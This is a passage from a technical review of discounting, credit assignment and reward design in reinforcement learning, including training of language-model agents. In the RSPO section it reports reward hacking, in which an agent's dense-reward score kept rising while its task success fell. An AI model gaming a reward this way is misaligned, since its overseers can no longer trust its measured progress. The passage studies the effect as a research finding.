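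If a designer already has a rough idea of how good each state is, the agent can use it in place of the part of the future that a short horizon cuts off. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, call this forecast a heuristic, h(s). They choose a number λ between 0 and 1, lower the discount factor from γ to λγ, and add (1 − λ)γh(s′) to the reward for reaching state s′. The agent then learns from the target

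r + γ[(1 − λ)h(s′) + λV(s′)]

The value of the next state is now a weighted average of the forecast and the agent's own estimate. At λ = 1 the agent solves the original task, and at λ = 0 it relies entirely on the forecast and looks one step ahead. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the training discount factor is about 0.94, so the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to 17. If the forecast equals the true value under the best policy, the agent still learns the best policy for the original horizon.

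Potential-based shaping can use the same forecast as its potential, but it leaves the discount factor γ unchanged, so a standard learner still estimates the long-run consequences itself. Cheng and colleagues show that their method is equivalent to combining shaping with a lower γ. Lowering γ alone, as Jiang and colleagues do, is the special case of this method where the forecast is zero everywhere.

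The forecast does not have to be accurate in absolute terms, because adding the same constant to every state's forecast does not change the agent's behaviour. In an example with a row of ten cells, halving the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.45 without a forecast made the agent act myopically. A forecast based on the returns of an agent moving at random restored the best behaviour. The random agent earned little, but the forecast ranked the cells in roughly the right order. A forecast based on the myopic agent's own returns did not help at that horizon.

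A bad forecast can therefore keep the agent myopic. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a forecast that is off by at most 1 in any state can reduce the agent's return by about 35 in the worst case. Cheng and colleagues limit this risk by raising λ towards 1 during training, so that the agent relies on the forecast early and on its own experience later. They also recommend pessimistic forecasts, which never exceed the return that some known policy can achieve.

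They tested the method on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per setting. In a reaching task with uninformative rewards, the agent learned quickly when given a forecast based on the distance to the target, while the standard algorithm and potential-based shaping did poorly. In four tasks with dense rewards, forecasts learned from earlier data also sped up learning, though one robot gained little and another may have settled on a worse policy.

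Lowering the discount factor in the same way but with a forecast of zero did not improve results further. Cheng and colleagues had already tuned γ for each task, so the standard algorithm probably had little left to gain from a shorter horizon alone. For the hopping robot, a λ of about 0.95 worked well and values above 0.98 did worse, which suggests that the agent benefited from the shorter horizon as well as the forecast.

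### Learning several horizons at once

If the best horizon lengthens as data accumulate, a designer can start with a low discount factor and raise it during training. OpenAI did this with its system for the video game Dota 2, as Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019) note in *Separating value functions across time-scales*. The paper's method, TD(Δ), learns value estimates for all the horizons together and uses the short-horizon estimates to help learn the long-horizon ones.

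TD(Δ) takes a series of discount factors, each with about twice the effective horizon of the one before. It learns the value at the shortest horizon in the usual way. For each longer horizon, it learns only the difference from the previous one, W₂ = V₂ − V₁, which has its own recursion:

W₂(s) = expected value of (γ₂ − γ₁)V₁(s′) + γ₂W₂(s′)

Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step. The values are 10 with γ₁ = 0.9 and 20 with γ₂ = 0.95, so the difference is 10. The recursion gives the same answer, 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 10 = 10. Adding the differences to the shortest-horizon value recovers the long-horizon value, so the agent's objective stays the same.

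Splitting a value function by horizon lets each part have its own learning settings. The short-horizon values settle quickly and then provide a steady signal for learning the longer ones. Romoff and colleagues proved that, for simple value functions, giving every part equivalent settings makes the method identical to ordinary temporal-difference learning, so any gain must come from treating the parts differently. They report improvements mainly on Atari games with dense rewards.

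Learning several horizons also seems to explain the Atari results of Fedus and colleagues. Their hyperbolic agent beat the baseline on 14 of 19 games, but it did no better than a version that also learned several horizons and acted on only one. Their network uses a shared representation of the game, with a small output for each discount factor. Learning to predict rewards at several horizons probably makes that representation more useful, whichever horizon the agent acts on. Acting on only one also avoids the time inconsistency that can arise from adding together the values for different horizons.

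The algorithm of Samiei and colleagues keeps a separate table of action values for each discount factor and combines the values. A small network learns how much weight to give each horizon, depending on the state. The network trains on prediction errors calculated with γ = 1, so the undiscounted objective determines the weights even though nearly all the tables discount the future.

The test used three tasks. In the first, the clustered rewards, the best horizon was 16 to 32 steps, and it was longer when the rewards were more spread out. In the second, where the agent had to reach a goal and avoid lava, any horizon from 32 to 512 steps worked well. In the third, the time-limited jackpot, the best horizon was about 128 steps.

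Samiei and colleagues trained the mixture on the three tasks in turn, for 4,000 episodes each, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. After each switch, the agent learned to collect between 36 and 40 of the 40 available points, close to what the best single-horizon agents collected. In the third task, the agent learned to reach the jackpot, worth 36 points, in every run, but it was less reliable at collecting the small rewards that made up the other 4.

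The mixture was less successful at identifying the best horizon. In the second task, it put most weight on horizons outside the range that worked well in two of the ten seeds. In the third, it settled on horizons of 32 to 128 steps in four seeds, but in five it favoured horizons that performed poorly when used alone. The agents in these five seeds still reached the jackpot, although in some cases an agent using only the favoured discount factor could not. The mixture can therefore perform well without finding a good single horizon, so its weights are a poor guide to how far ahead an agent needs to look in a given task.

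The experiment made adaptation easier than it would be in practice. Each time the task changed, Samiei and colleagues reset the agent's exploration and gave it a learning rate chosen for the new task, so the agent did not have to detect the change itself. They tested the method only on small grids with tables of values and did not compare it with other ways of adapting the discount factor.

Samiei and colleagues are motivated partly by neuroscience. They cite two 2025 studies, by Masset and colleagues and by Sousa and colleagues, as evidence that different dopamine neurons discount future rewards at different rates. Many researchers interpret the activity of dopamine neurons as a signal of the difference between expected and actual reward, much like the error in temporal-difference learning. A brain whose neurons had different discount rates could learn about several horizons in parallel,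 but the rates alone don't explain how it might weigh those horizons when choosing an action.

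## Why do agents miss delayed rewards that their objective counts in full?

An agent trained with γ = 1, which gives a late reward its full weight, can still learn to take a smaller reward that comes sooner. The agent may never find the late reward, and even if it does, the learning algorithm may need many episodes to link that reward to the decision that led to it.

### One step back per episode

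Suppose an agent chooses between two branches. One gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The other is a chain of five moves with no further choices, and the fifth move gives a reward of 10. All value estimates start at zero. The agent uses one-step temporal-difference learning, which updates the estimate for each move by shifting it a fraction α of the way towards the reward that follows plus the current estimate for the next move.

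On the first walk along the chain, only the estimate for the fifth move changes, because the first four moves earn nothing and lead to moves with an estimated value of zero. On the second walk, the estimate for the fourth move changes too, because that move now leads to one with a positive estimated value. Each walk extends the changes back by one move, so the estimate for the first move stays at zero until the fifth walk. The immediate reward changes the estimate for its own branch on the first try. With α = 0.1, the estimates grow as follows.

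| Times the agent has taken the branch | Last move of the chain | First move of the chain | Immediate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 0.0001 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 0.016 | 0.65 |
| 26 | 9.4 | 1.12 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 5.69 | 0.99 |

An agent that has taken the immediate reward many times values it at nearly 1, so the chain looks better only after 26 walks through it. If the agent enters the chain only when it explores, say in 5 per cent of episodes, it needs about 520 episodes to complete those walks. Until then it behaves just like an agent with a low discount factor, except that more training fixes the problem.

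### Full returns and noise

A full-return (Monte Carlo) update moves the value of every action in an episode towards the return that followed it. In the chain, the first move's value rises to 1 after one walk and to 1.9 after two, so the agent finds the better branch almost at once.

The drawback is that each return also includes every unrelated reward along the way. Suppose two actions differ by 1 in a late reward, and each step in between adds a random reward with a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 steps, the noise in the return has a standard deviation of 10, so the agent needs about 800 episodes with each action before the difference is twice its standard error. With five steps, it needs only 40 episodes with each action.

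Eligibility traces are a compromise between the two methods. They also apply each one-step error to earlier actions, multiplying the credit by λ for each step back. At λ = 0.9, an action 50 steps before the reward gets only 0.5 per cent as much credit as the most recent action, whether or not it caused the reward.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, built a small task that shows both weaknesses. The agent's first action decides whether the last reward is good or bad, but the states in between look the same either way. An agent that used value estimates for these states could not learn which action was better, however long it trained, because both actions led to the same estimate. An agent that used full returns solved the task, but it did worse as the researchers added noise to the intermediate rewards.

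### Rewards that random exploration never finds

Neither kind of update helps until the agent has reached the reward. If reaching it takes n particular actions in a row and the agent picks each with probability p, an attempt succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.5, this is 1 in 32 for five actions, 1 in 1,024 for ten and about 1 in a million for 20.

Small intermediate rewards can shorten this search or mislead the agent, as they did in the grids of Dann and colleagues. They measure the difference with a single number, the myopic exploration gap. For a given policy, they take each better policy and divide its improvement in return by √c, where c is larger the more rarely the agent's random exploration produces the better policy's states and actions. The gap is the largest result. They prove that the number of episodes an agent spends on poor policies grows at most roughly as 1/gap², and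 that in some tasks nearly that many are unavoidable.

In these grids, the agent makes any particular random move with probability 0.025 at ε = 0.1. When only the goal gives a reward, the gap for many poor policies is ½ × 0.025^6.5, and 1/gap² is about 3 × 10²¹. With helpful rewards of 1/26 every three steps, the gap is at least 1/26 × 0.025^1.5, and 1/gap² is at most 43 million. These values of 1/gap² are factors in a worst-case bound and don't predict training time, but they show a trade-off. A reward of 1/26 is harder to distinguish from no reward than the goal's reward of 1, which multiplies the bound by 169. But the agent needs to get only three moves right by chance instead of 13, which divides the bound by 40¹⁰.

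A task that is easy to plan can still be hard to explore. Dann and colleagues note that even when the best policy is to take the highest immediate reward at every step, distracting rewards slightly farther away can mislead an agent that explores at random.

### Gains that need several changed actions

Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, estimate how very small changes to the policy would affect the expected return, then move the policy in the best direction. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) shows that this procedure is itself myopic when the policy cannot treat every state separately.

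One example has two states, left and right. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step it stays in the left state, 0 for each step it stays in the right state, and −2 for each move between them. It cannot tell the states apart, so its policy is a single number θ, the probability of choosing "right" in either state. It starts in the left state 60 per cent of the time. With a discount factor γ of 0.8, the expected return is −1.2 if it always chooses right and −5.4 if it always chooses left.

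An agent that always chooses left has a discounted cost of 5 from the left state. If it tries "right" once there, it incurs a cost of 2 to leave, 2 to come back and then 1 per step, which raises the discounted cost to 6.8. Trying "right" once in the right state lowers the cost from 6 to 4.8, but the agent spends little time there. Overall, a slightly higher θ raises the cost, so the gradient pushes θ back to zero.

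From the left state, moving right increases total reward only if the agent chooses right at least four times in a row. If it chooses right with probability θ = 0.01, this happens once in 100 million attempts. Such sequences don't affect the gradient at θ = 0, because the probability of choosing right two or more times shrinks faster than θ. Training reaches the good policy only if θ starts above about 0.32. An agent that could distinguish the states, and started in both often enough, would avoid this problem. It would first learn to stay in the right state, which would then make moving there worthwhile.

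DeWeese and Qu address this by testing each change for longer. Every k steps, the agent draws one complete policy, here "always left" or "always right", and follows it until the next draw. With k = 3, trying "right" from the left state has a cost of 5.07, almost the same as staying, and from the right state it has a cost of 3.07 instead of 6. The gradient now favours "right", so the agent is no longer trapped.

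They also prove that wherever this method stops, its expected cost is within 8γᵏg/(1 − γ) of the best deterministic policy the agent can represent, where g is the largest possible cost of one step. In the example, the bound falls below 1 only at k = 20, although k = 3 was enough. At γ = 0.99 and g = 1, bringing the bound below 1 requires k of about 665, more than six effective horizons, and longer tests take more computation. The theory assumes that the environment's transitions and costs are known, and the simulations cover only small examples, so the method's value in large tasks is unknown.

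### Moving the reward to the steps that earned it

An algorithm can try to make a late reward easier to learn from by giving it earlier. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a neural network to predict an episode's final return from the steps so far. The network is an LSTM, which keeps a running memory as it processes a sequence. Each step's new reward is the change in the prediction.

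Suppose the agent picks up a key and opens a door 50 steps later for a reward of 1. The network predicts a return of 0.1 at the start, 0.6 once the agent has the key and 1 when the door opens. RUDDER gives rewards of 0.1 at the start, 0.5 for the key and 0.4 at the door. The agent can learn the value of picking up the key from the reward it gets at that step, without waiting for the door's reward to propagate back.

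RUDDER replaces the original reward, whereas shaping bonuses leave it in place. A final correction makes the new rewards add up to the original return in every episode, so the best policies stay the same without discounting, even if RUDDER predicts returns poorly. However, Arjona-Medina and colleagues say it is difficult to prove that the algorithm finds one of these policies. Poor predictions leave most of the reward in the correction at the end, where it is as delayed as before. If the predictions are perfect, the expected sum of future rewards is always zero, so the agent needs to learn only immediate rewards.

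One test of RUDDER sets an immediate reward against a delayed one. The agent makes 20 moves, but only the first two affect its reward. Going up and then right gives a reward of -50 immediately and 150 at the end, while anything else gives 50 immediately. Q-learning with eligibility traces needed about 187,000 episodes to solve the task. The best shaping method, whose potential came from an LSTM's predictions, needed about 36,000, and RUDDER needed about 1,000.

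In another task, the first action determines the expected final reward, but random events along the way add a lot of noise. The table gives the average number of episodes each method needed.

| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Full returns | Q-learning with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |

Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe RUDDER's advantage as exponential in the delay, and they prove that one-step methods can need exponentially many updates. The Q-learning figures here grow more slowly than that. If they grew exponentially, every ten extra steps would multiply them by the same factor, but the factor falls from 2.6 to 1.8. RUDDER still has a large practical advantage, since its training time hardly changes with the delay.

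The gains were less consistent on 52 Atari games, where Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO and trained each version three times. Final scores were higher with RUDDER in 29 games, lower in 21 and equal in two. It did best in games with long delays, raising the score from 56 to 192 in Bowling and from 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest. In Hero, the score fell from 32,383 to 15,068, which the researchers attribute to spurious rewards from the LSTM. Both versions scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for being hard to explore, where RUDDER could not help because it can only reassign rewards that the agent has earned.

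*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two later methods that simplify the prediction problem. One gives every step an equal share of the return. The other fits the return using the estimated rewards of a random selection of steps, which takes less computation but loses some accuracy.

### Attention-based rewards without a guarantee

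Holmes and Chi use a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to turn a single final reward into per-step rewards. They train it on recorded episodes to predict the return. Its attention weights set how much each input contributes to the output. To obtain the reward for one step, they set the final attention weights for all other steps to zero and take the resulting prediction.

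These rewards don't have to add up to the original return, so the best policy may change. A wrongly positive reward can also bring back the loitering problem. In a grid where the agent must avoid a cliff, Holmes and Chi found that such a reward could make the agent enter the same state repeatedly, and that LSTM-based methods tended to have this problem.

Experiments with the ARES method covered 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm, with ten runs each. When the recordings came from an agent that gradually became an expert, ARES did well in ten combinations and poorly in three. In the ten, it often came close to an agent that received the original rewards immediately. Recordings of expert behaviour are hard to obtain when the reward really is delayed, so the results with recordings of random behaviour are more informative. With those, ARES beat training on the delayed reward in seven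 combinations, did about as well in four and did worse in two. For some simulated robots, 1,000 or 2,000 recorded steps were enough to produce a gain.

### Asking which action made the outcome likely

Hindsight credit assignment, the method Harutyunyan and colleagues propose, leaves rewards where they are and changes how much each action learns from them. Let π(a|x) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state x, and let h(a|x, y) be the probability that it took a, given that it later reached state y. The algorithm multiplies the reward at y by

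h(a|x, y) / π(a|x)

Suppose the agent picks up the key in 10 per cent of episodes, and half of those end with the door open and a reward of 1. The agent had the key in every successful episode, so h = 1 and the ratio is 1/0.1 = 10. The average reward over all episodes is 0.05, so the value of picking up the key is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, which is correct. An irrelevant action, such as a detour, is as common in successful episodes as in other episodes. Its ratio is therefore 1, and the reward does not count for or against it when actions are compared, however soon the reward follows.

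This rewriting of the action value is exact if h is correct and the agent takes every action with some positive probability. It also lets one episode update the values of actions the agent did not take. But the agent must learn h from experience, and h changes whenever the policy does. Errors in h matter most for rare actions. If π(a|x) is 0.01, an error of 0.02 in h changes the ratio of h to π(a|x) by 2.

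Harutyunyan and colleagues ran 100 trials on each of three small tasks and left larger ones to future work. On the task with identical intermediate states, their method was the least affected by noise. But a variant that conditions on the total return instead of later states did no better on that task than the standard algorithm, because it also had to model the noise. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) describes practical difficulties in estimating the ratio with deep networks, and *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) notes that h is usually unknown.

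### When people learn too little from late feedback

People can make the same kind of error when delay has no effect on payment. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026) had 226 people choose repeatedly between coloured or patterned shapes across two studies. Participants saw some of the points from each choice immediately and the rest after their next choice. Both sets of points counted equally towards a payment at the end of the session, so participants had no reason to prefer points that appeared sooner. The display showed which choice had earned each set of points.

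Participants nevertheless gave the immediate part 2.4 times as much weight as the delayed part in the first study and 1.4 times as much in the second. In the first study, they chose correctly 88 per cent of the time when the better option also had the larger immediate part, but only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, when the worse option did. In the second study, the figures were 77 and 62 per cent.

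Cotet and colleagues favour the explanation that people learn more slowly from delayed feedback. In a standard learning model, the average learning rate was 0.27 for the immediate part and 0.14 for the delayed part in the first study, and 0.23 and 0.18 in the second. In another study, participants also remembered the delayed parts less accurately, with an average error of 2.7 points versus 2.0 for the immediate parts.

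Slower learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The bias grew during the experiment, whereas it should shrink if slow learners catch up with practice. Across four studies with 263 participants, a model that differed only in its learning rates for immediate and delayed rewards fitted 13 per cent of people best. A model that only weighted the two rewards differently at the moment of choice fitted 31 per cent best, one with both differences 22 per cent, and one with neither 33 per cent.

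The researchers also tested whether people learn more from immediate feedback because it feels more like the result of their own choice. Another 57 participants watched someone else's first 63 choices before making their own, and still gave the immediate part about 1.8 times as much weight as the delayed part. Eye-tracking showed that people looked at the immediate part only slightly more, about 53 per cent of the time, and those who looked at it more were not consistently more biased.

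An observer who saw only the choices could mistake this bias for impatience. Weighting immediate rewards 2.4 times as heavily as delayed ones looks like a discount factor of about 0.42 per trial, although the participants had no reason to discount. Cotet and colleagues found little evidence that the bias is related to impatience. In the first study, people with a stronger bias were more impatient in hypothetical choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one in a month, but this link did not replicate.

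## How do step rewards and final rewards combine in training language-model agents?

A language-model agent usually works in turns. In each turn it writes some text, such as a search query or a command, and the environment returns a result. *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training set-up, in which a task can take more than 30 turns and the agent receives a reward only after the last one, 1 for success or 0 for failure. With γ = 1, the objective is not myopic, but the agent has to learn from a single number which of its many turns were good.

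Lowering γ does not help. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on text adventures in which it had to find and use objects. With all other settings equal, the model solved 78 per cent of test games at γ = 1 and 66 per cent at 0.99. Their algorithm counts every token as a step, so γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 tokens, and a reward 400 tokens away keeps about 2 per cent of its weight.

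### One score for every turn

Many of these agents train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares the results. If attempt i earns a total reward of Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then makes every token in the attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

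Suppose an agent has to buy a particular lamp from an online shop and succeeds in two of eight attempts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the advantage is +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. In one of the successes, the agent searches with good keywords, opens the wrong lamp, goes back and buys the right one. All four turns receive +1.73, including the wrong click. The same search at the start of a failed attempt receives −0.58.

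Over many attempts these errors average out. If the agent opens the wrong lamp in one of the two successes and three of the six failures, the credits for that click add up to zero (1.73 − 3 × 0.58). If it uses the good keywords in both successes and two of the failures, the average credit for the search is +0.58. But like other full-return methods, GRPO needs many attempts to distinguish good turns from bad ones.

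The agent also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt has the same result, because all the advantages are zero. At a success rate of 4 per cent, this happens in about 72 per cent of groups of eight. Process rewards can provide a signal in those groups and help distinguish between turns within an attempt, but not every way of adding them does both.

### Adding process rewards to the total

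The simplest method is to give each attempt a weighted sum of its outcome and a process score:

R = (1 − w) × outcome + w × process score

*SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) gives the process score a weight of w = 0.3. A second language model grades each subgoal in the attempt against a checklist for that type of reasoning, and the process score is a weighted average of the grades. If the outcome and the process score both lie between 0 and 1, a failed attempt earns at most w and a successful one at least 1 − w. With w below 0.5, every success therefore outranks every failure, and the process score only affects the ranking within each group.

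A small weight gives less protection than this suggests. If all the attempts in a group fail, only their process scores differ. GRPO then divides a difference proportional to the weight w by a standard deviation also proportional to w, so w cancels. With w = 0.01, the agent learns from the process score in such a group as strongly as it would with w = 0.9. This helps when successes are rare and the process score is reliable, but if the grader makes mistakes, the agent learns those at full strength too. *EIBench* (2026), which trains models to handle emotional conversations, limits this magnification by setting a minimum for the standard deviation.

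Adding process rewards to the total does not solve the problem of the wrong click, because every turn in an attempt still gets the same advantage. Potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero has no effect here, because it shifts the return of every attempt at a task by the same amount, and GRPO removes that shift when it subtracts the mean.

### Giving each turn its own advantage

To assign credit to each turn separately, the algorithm has to compare what followed each one. Wei and colleagues did this in 2025 with MT-GRPO, a version of GRPO with turn-level advantages. GiGPO, a related method, looks for turns at which several attempts had the same observation. If four attempts reach the same page of lamps, and only the two that open the right lamp succeed, the right click gets positive credit and the wrong one gets negative credit. GiGPO makes this comparison using the final reward,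 so it needs no new reward, but it works only when observations repeat. Attempts that see the same page may also have different histories.

Credit for single turns is more specific than credit for the whole attempt, but it is based on fewer comparisons, so combining the two may work better than using either alone. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

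| Weight on turn-level credit | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85.9% |
| 0.25 | 91.2% |
| 0.5 | 93.1% |
| 0.75 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 84.6% |

A rule that gave turn-level credit more weight whenever the model had written text to which it assigned a low probability reached 96.9 per cent success. When the researchers shuffled these weights among the turns of each attempt, success fell to 88.5 per cent, about four points below the result with a constant weight of 0.75, although the average weight was nearly the same. Either random variation in the weights is itself harmful, or results differ by several points between training runs by chance. The scores also come from the best of many checkpoints (saved versions of the model), which inflates them all.

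*Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern from mixing turn-level and token-level credit in agents that read images. An equal mixture was best on all three tasks. In the puzzle game Sokoban, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.59 for token-level credit alone and 0.38 for turn-level credit alone. On another task, however, the scores were 0.98, 0.73, 1.00, 0.73 and 0.25 as the turn-level weight rose from 0 to 1. These scores rise and fall too irregularly to reflect a smooth trade-off, so small differences between neighbouring weights probably mean little.

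Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use a critic, a network that estimates the chance of success at every point in the attempt. They give no process rewards and keep γ = 1. The change in the critic's estimate over turn t is δₜ, with the actual result replacing the estimate at the end. The turn's advantage also includes a share λ of the next turn's advantage:

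Aₜ = δₜ + λAₜ₊₁

For the successful purchase of the lamp, with invented estimates and λ = 0.8, this gives the following credits.

| Turn | Chance of success before and after | Change | Turn-level advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with good keywords | 0.25 → 0.50 | +0.25 | 0.49 | 1.73 |
| Open the wrong lamp | 0.50 → 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 1.73 |
| Go back | 0.40 → 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.50 | 1.73 |
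| Buy the right lamp | 0.50 → 1 | +0.50 | 0.50 | 1.73 |

The wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered and succeeded, but it gets less than the other turns. At λ = 0, its credit would be −0.10, and credit assignment would depend entirely on the critic being right. Reducing credit per turn rather than per token also preserves more of it over long distances. With λ = 0.8, about a third remains after five turns, whereas a reduction of 5 per cent per token would remove nearly all of it over a single turn of 200 tokens.

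A further step redistributes credit among the tokens within a turn without changing the turn's average. On a difficult search benchmark, a model of 4 billion parameters trained with the full method answered 48.1 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 40.9 per cent for PPO and 39.3 per cent for GRPO. Without the differences between tokens, the score fell to 41.8 per cent, so assigning credit by turn did not produce the full gain on its own. In a test of automation tasks, GRPO scored 4.3 per cent, PPO 11.7 and the full method 13.3. PPO has a critic and GRPO does not, so most of the improvement over GRPO there probably came from using a critic. Ren and colleagues ran each setting once when testing the method's components.

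### More frequent rewards in games and software

Wang and Ammanabrolu varied how often a model with 7 billion parameters received rewards while training on simple quests in TextWorld, a generator of text adventures. The rewards came roughly every ten steps, every three steps or almost every step. They compared PPO with RLOO, which has no critic and measures each attempt's return against the average of the other attempts.

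| Average number of steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

The untrained model succeeded in 29 per cent of games, so PPO training with the intermediate scheme did not improve it. With RLOO, both denser schemes scored 20 points higher than sparse rewards. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that designers should adjust reward density to the algorithm, and warn that badly chosen intermediate rewards can mislead the agent. With 100 test games, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 7 points. PPO's drop from 41 to 29 per cent could therefore partly be chance, but its rise to 58 per cent is harder to attribute to chance.

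The choice of algorithm mattered at least as much. On short TextWorld quests, a smaller model that started at 15 per cent reached 88 per cent with PPO, 51 per cent with RLOO and 18 per cent with GRPO.

In SWE-Gym, where agents fix bugs in real software, Wang and Ammanabrolu compared ways of grading the result. Training with a reward given only when all the tests passed raised the score from 4 per cent to 4.2 per cent. A reward equal to the share of tests passed raised it to 22 per cent. They used GRPO with four attempts per group, and at a success rate of 4 per cent or less, all four attempts fail in at least 85 per cent of groups. The finer reward can differ between failed attempts, so the agent can learn from those groups too.

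Like the reward for near misses in the film-quotation task, this reward depends only on the finished result. Part of its advantage may also come from how the agents were scored. Wang and Ammanabrolu state that their SWE-Gym scores are shares of tests passed. If so, the second agent trained directly on the measure they used to judge it. Learned graders did much worse than real tests. When language models wrote the tests, the agents scored 7.2 or 9.3 per cent, depending on the model.

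### Dense rewards as a guide for exploration

A process reward can also stay out of the objective and still influence which attempts the agent learns from. In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) first tested what happens when the process reward is the objective. They trained a small language model to score each step so that the scores in an attempt add up to the final outcome, much as RUDDER redistributes a return. They then used GRPO to train an agent on these scores alone in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The average reward from these scores kept rising, but the agent's success rate rose at first and then fell.

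This is reward hacking, although Liu and colleagues do not identify the behaviour that earned the extra reward. The agent may have lengthened its attempts, because each step can score up to 1 and the step rewards can add up to more than the 1 given for a perfect outcome.

In each cycle of Reward-Swap Policy Optimization (RSPO), a copy of the agent trains for three updates on dense rewards and then attempts a new batch of tasks. RSPO discards the dense scores of these attempts and labels each attempt with its actual outcome. The original agent then trains for three updates on outcome rewards. In each update, seven-eighths of the data come from its own attempts and one-eighth from the copy's, favouring the copy's most successful ones. The original agent never trains on the dense reward, so a flaw in that reward can waste attempts but doesn't change what the agent is trained to maximise.

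The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Model size and algorithm | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with RSPO | WebShop | WebShop with RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 69.0% | 74.7% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| 1.5 billion, PPO | 68.0% | 76.6% | 57.3% | 69.3% |
| 1.5 billion, GiGPO | 88.8% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 78.4% | 80.2% | 68.5% | 75.0% |
| 7 billion, PPO | 80.7% | 83.1% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
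| 7 billion, GiGPO | 92.4% | 95.3% | 75.3% | 77.3% |

With the smaller model, RSPO added 5.5 to 12 points to GRPO and PPO. The gains were smaller on average with the larger model, though not for GRPO on WebShop. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the larger model already tries a wide enough variety of approaches on its own. The spreads between runs often overlap, but RSPO did better in all 12 comparisons, which is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

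Liu and colleagues matched the amount of data in each update of the final agent, but did not count the copy's attempts. Under their settings, a cycle of RSPO needs 896 attempts, while three ordinary GRPO updates need 384. But more attempts alone do not explain the gain. When the copy trained on outcome rewards instead, with everything else unchanged, success on WebShop was 64.1 per cent, about the same as plain GRPO. When the extra data came from the agent's own earlier attempts, success was 57.0 per cent. RSPO agents also revisited states less and less often during training, while GRPO agents did so increasingly often.

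The method's gain depends on how much data the copy supplies, how long the copy is trained, and how noisy the dense rewards are. In a separate set of WebShop runs, GRPO reached 61.7 per cent success and RSPO 66.4 per cent. Raising the copy's share of the data from one-eighth to a quarter reduced success to 54.7 per cent, probably because the data no longer resembled the agent's own behaviour. Training the copy for five or ten updates per cycle instead of three eliminated the gain, which fits the finding that dense rewards help at first and mislead later. Adding a little random noise to the dense rewards preserved most of the gain, but adding more reduced success to 60.9 per cent, no better than GRPO.

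### Training on single steps with known answers

For some tasks, the designer knows the correct sequence of steps in advance. *Klear-AgentForge* (Klear Team, 2025) mixed two kinds of training for an 8-billion-parameter model that uses software tools. In one, the agent completes a whole task and receives 1 if its format is correct and the task succeeds, and 0 otherwise. In the other, the agent sees a task and the tool calls made so far, and writes only the next call. It receives 1 if the tool, all the parameters and every data field match the known answer, and 0 otherwise.

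The second kind of training amounts to using γ = 0, since nothing after the next call affects the reward. This does not make the agent myopic as long as the known answers come from sequences that lead to success. However, requiring an exact match means the agent gets no reward for a different call that would have worked equally well. If the earlier calls are always correct, the agent also gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which it can get only from complete attempts.

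*Klear-AgentForge* gives an example of how to combine step and final rewards, but it does not report a test that isolates the effect of combining them. On a customer-service benchmark, the model completed 54.8 per cent of retail tasks and 32.0 per cent of airline tasks before reinforcement learning, and the final model completed 56.7 and 41.5 per cent. These gains reflect the whole later procedure, in which the Klear Team trained separate models for tool use and for coding and then merged them, so they do not yet show that combining the rewards works better than using either one alone.

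### How much weight the steps should have

Several groups have varied the weight on process rewards while keeping everything else fixed. Jiang and Ferraro tried four values of this weight, w. On a tool-use benchmark, their models scored 33.3 at w = 0.1, 51.3 at 0.3, 36.1 at 0.5 and 29.9 at 0.7. A weight of 0.3 was also best on two sets of mathematics problems. The decline at high weights is expected, because failed attempts with good-looking steps can then outrank successful ones. This does not explain the low score at 0.1, and they did not test a weight of zero.

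*CAREAgent* (2026) trains agents to write clinical orders and divides the reward among format, reasoning and final answer. Weighting these 1:3:6 gave a score of 31.9 on one benchmark, measured in F1, which combines precision and completeness. Swapping the weights of reasoning and final answer lowered the score to 27.7, and equal weights gave 27.9. On two other datasets, the differences were about one to two points.

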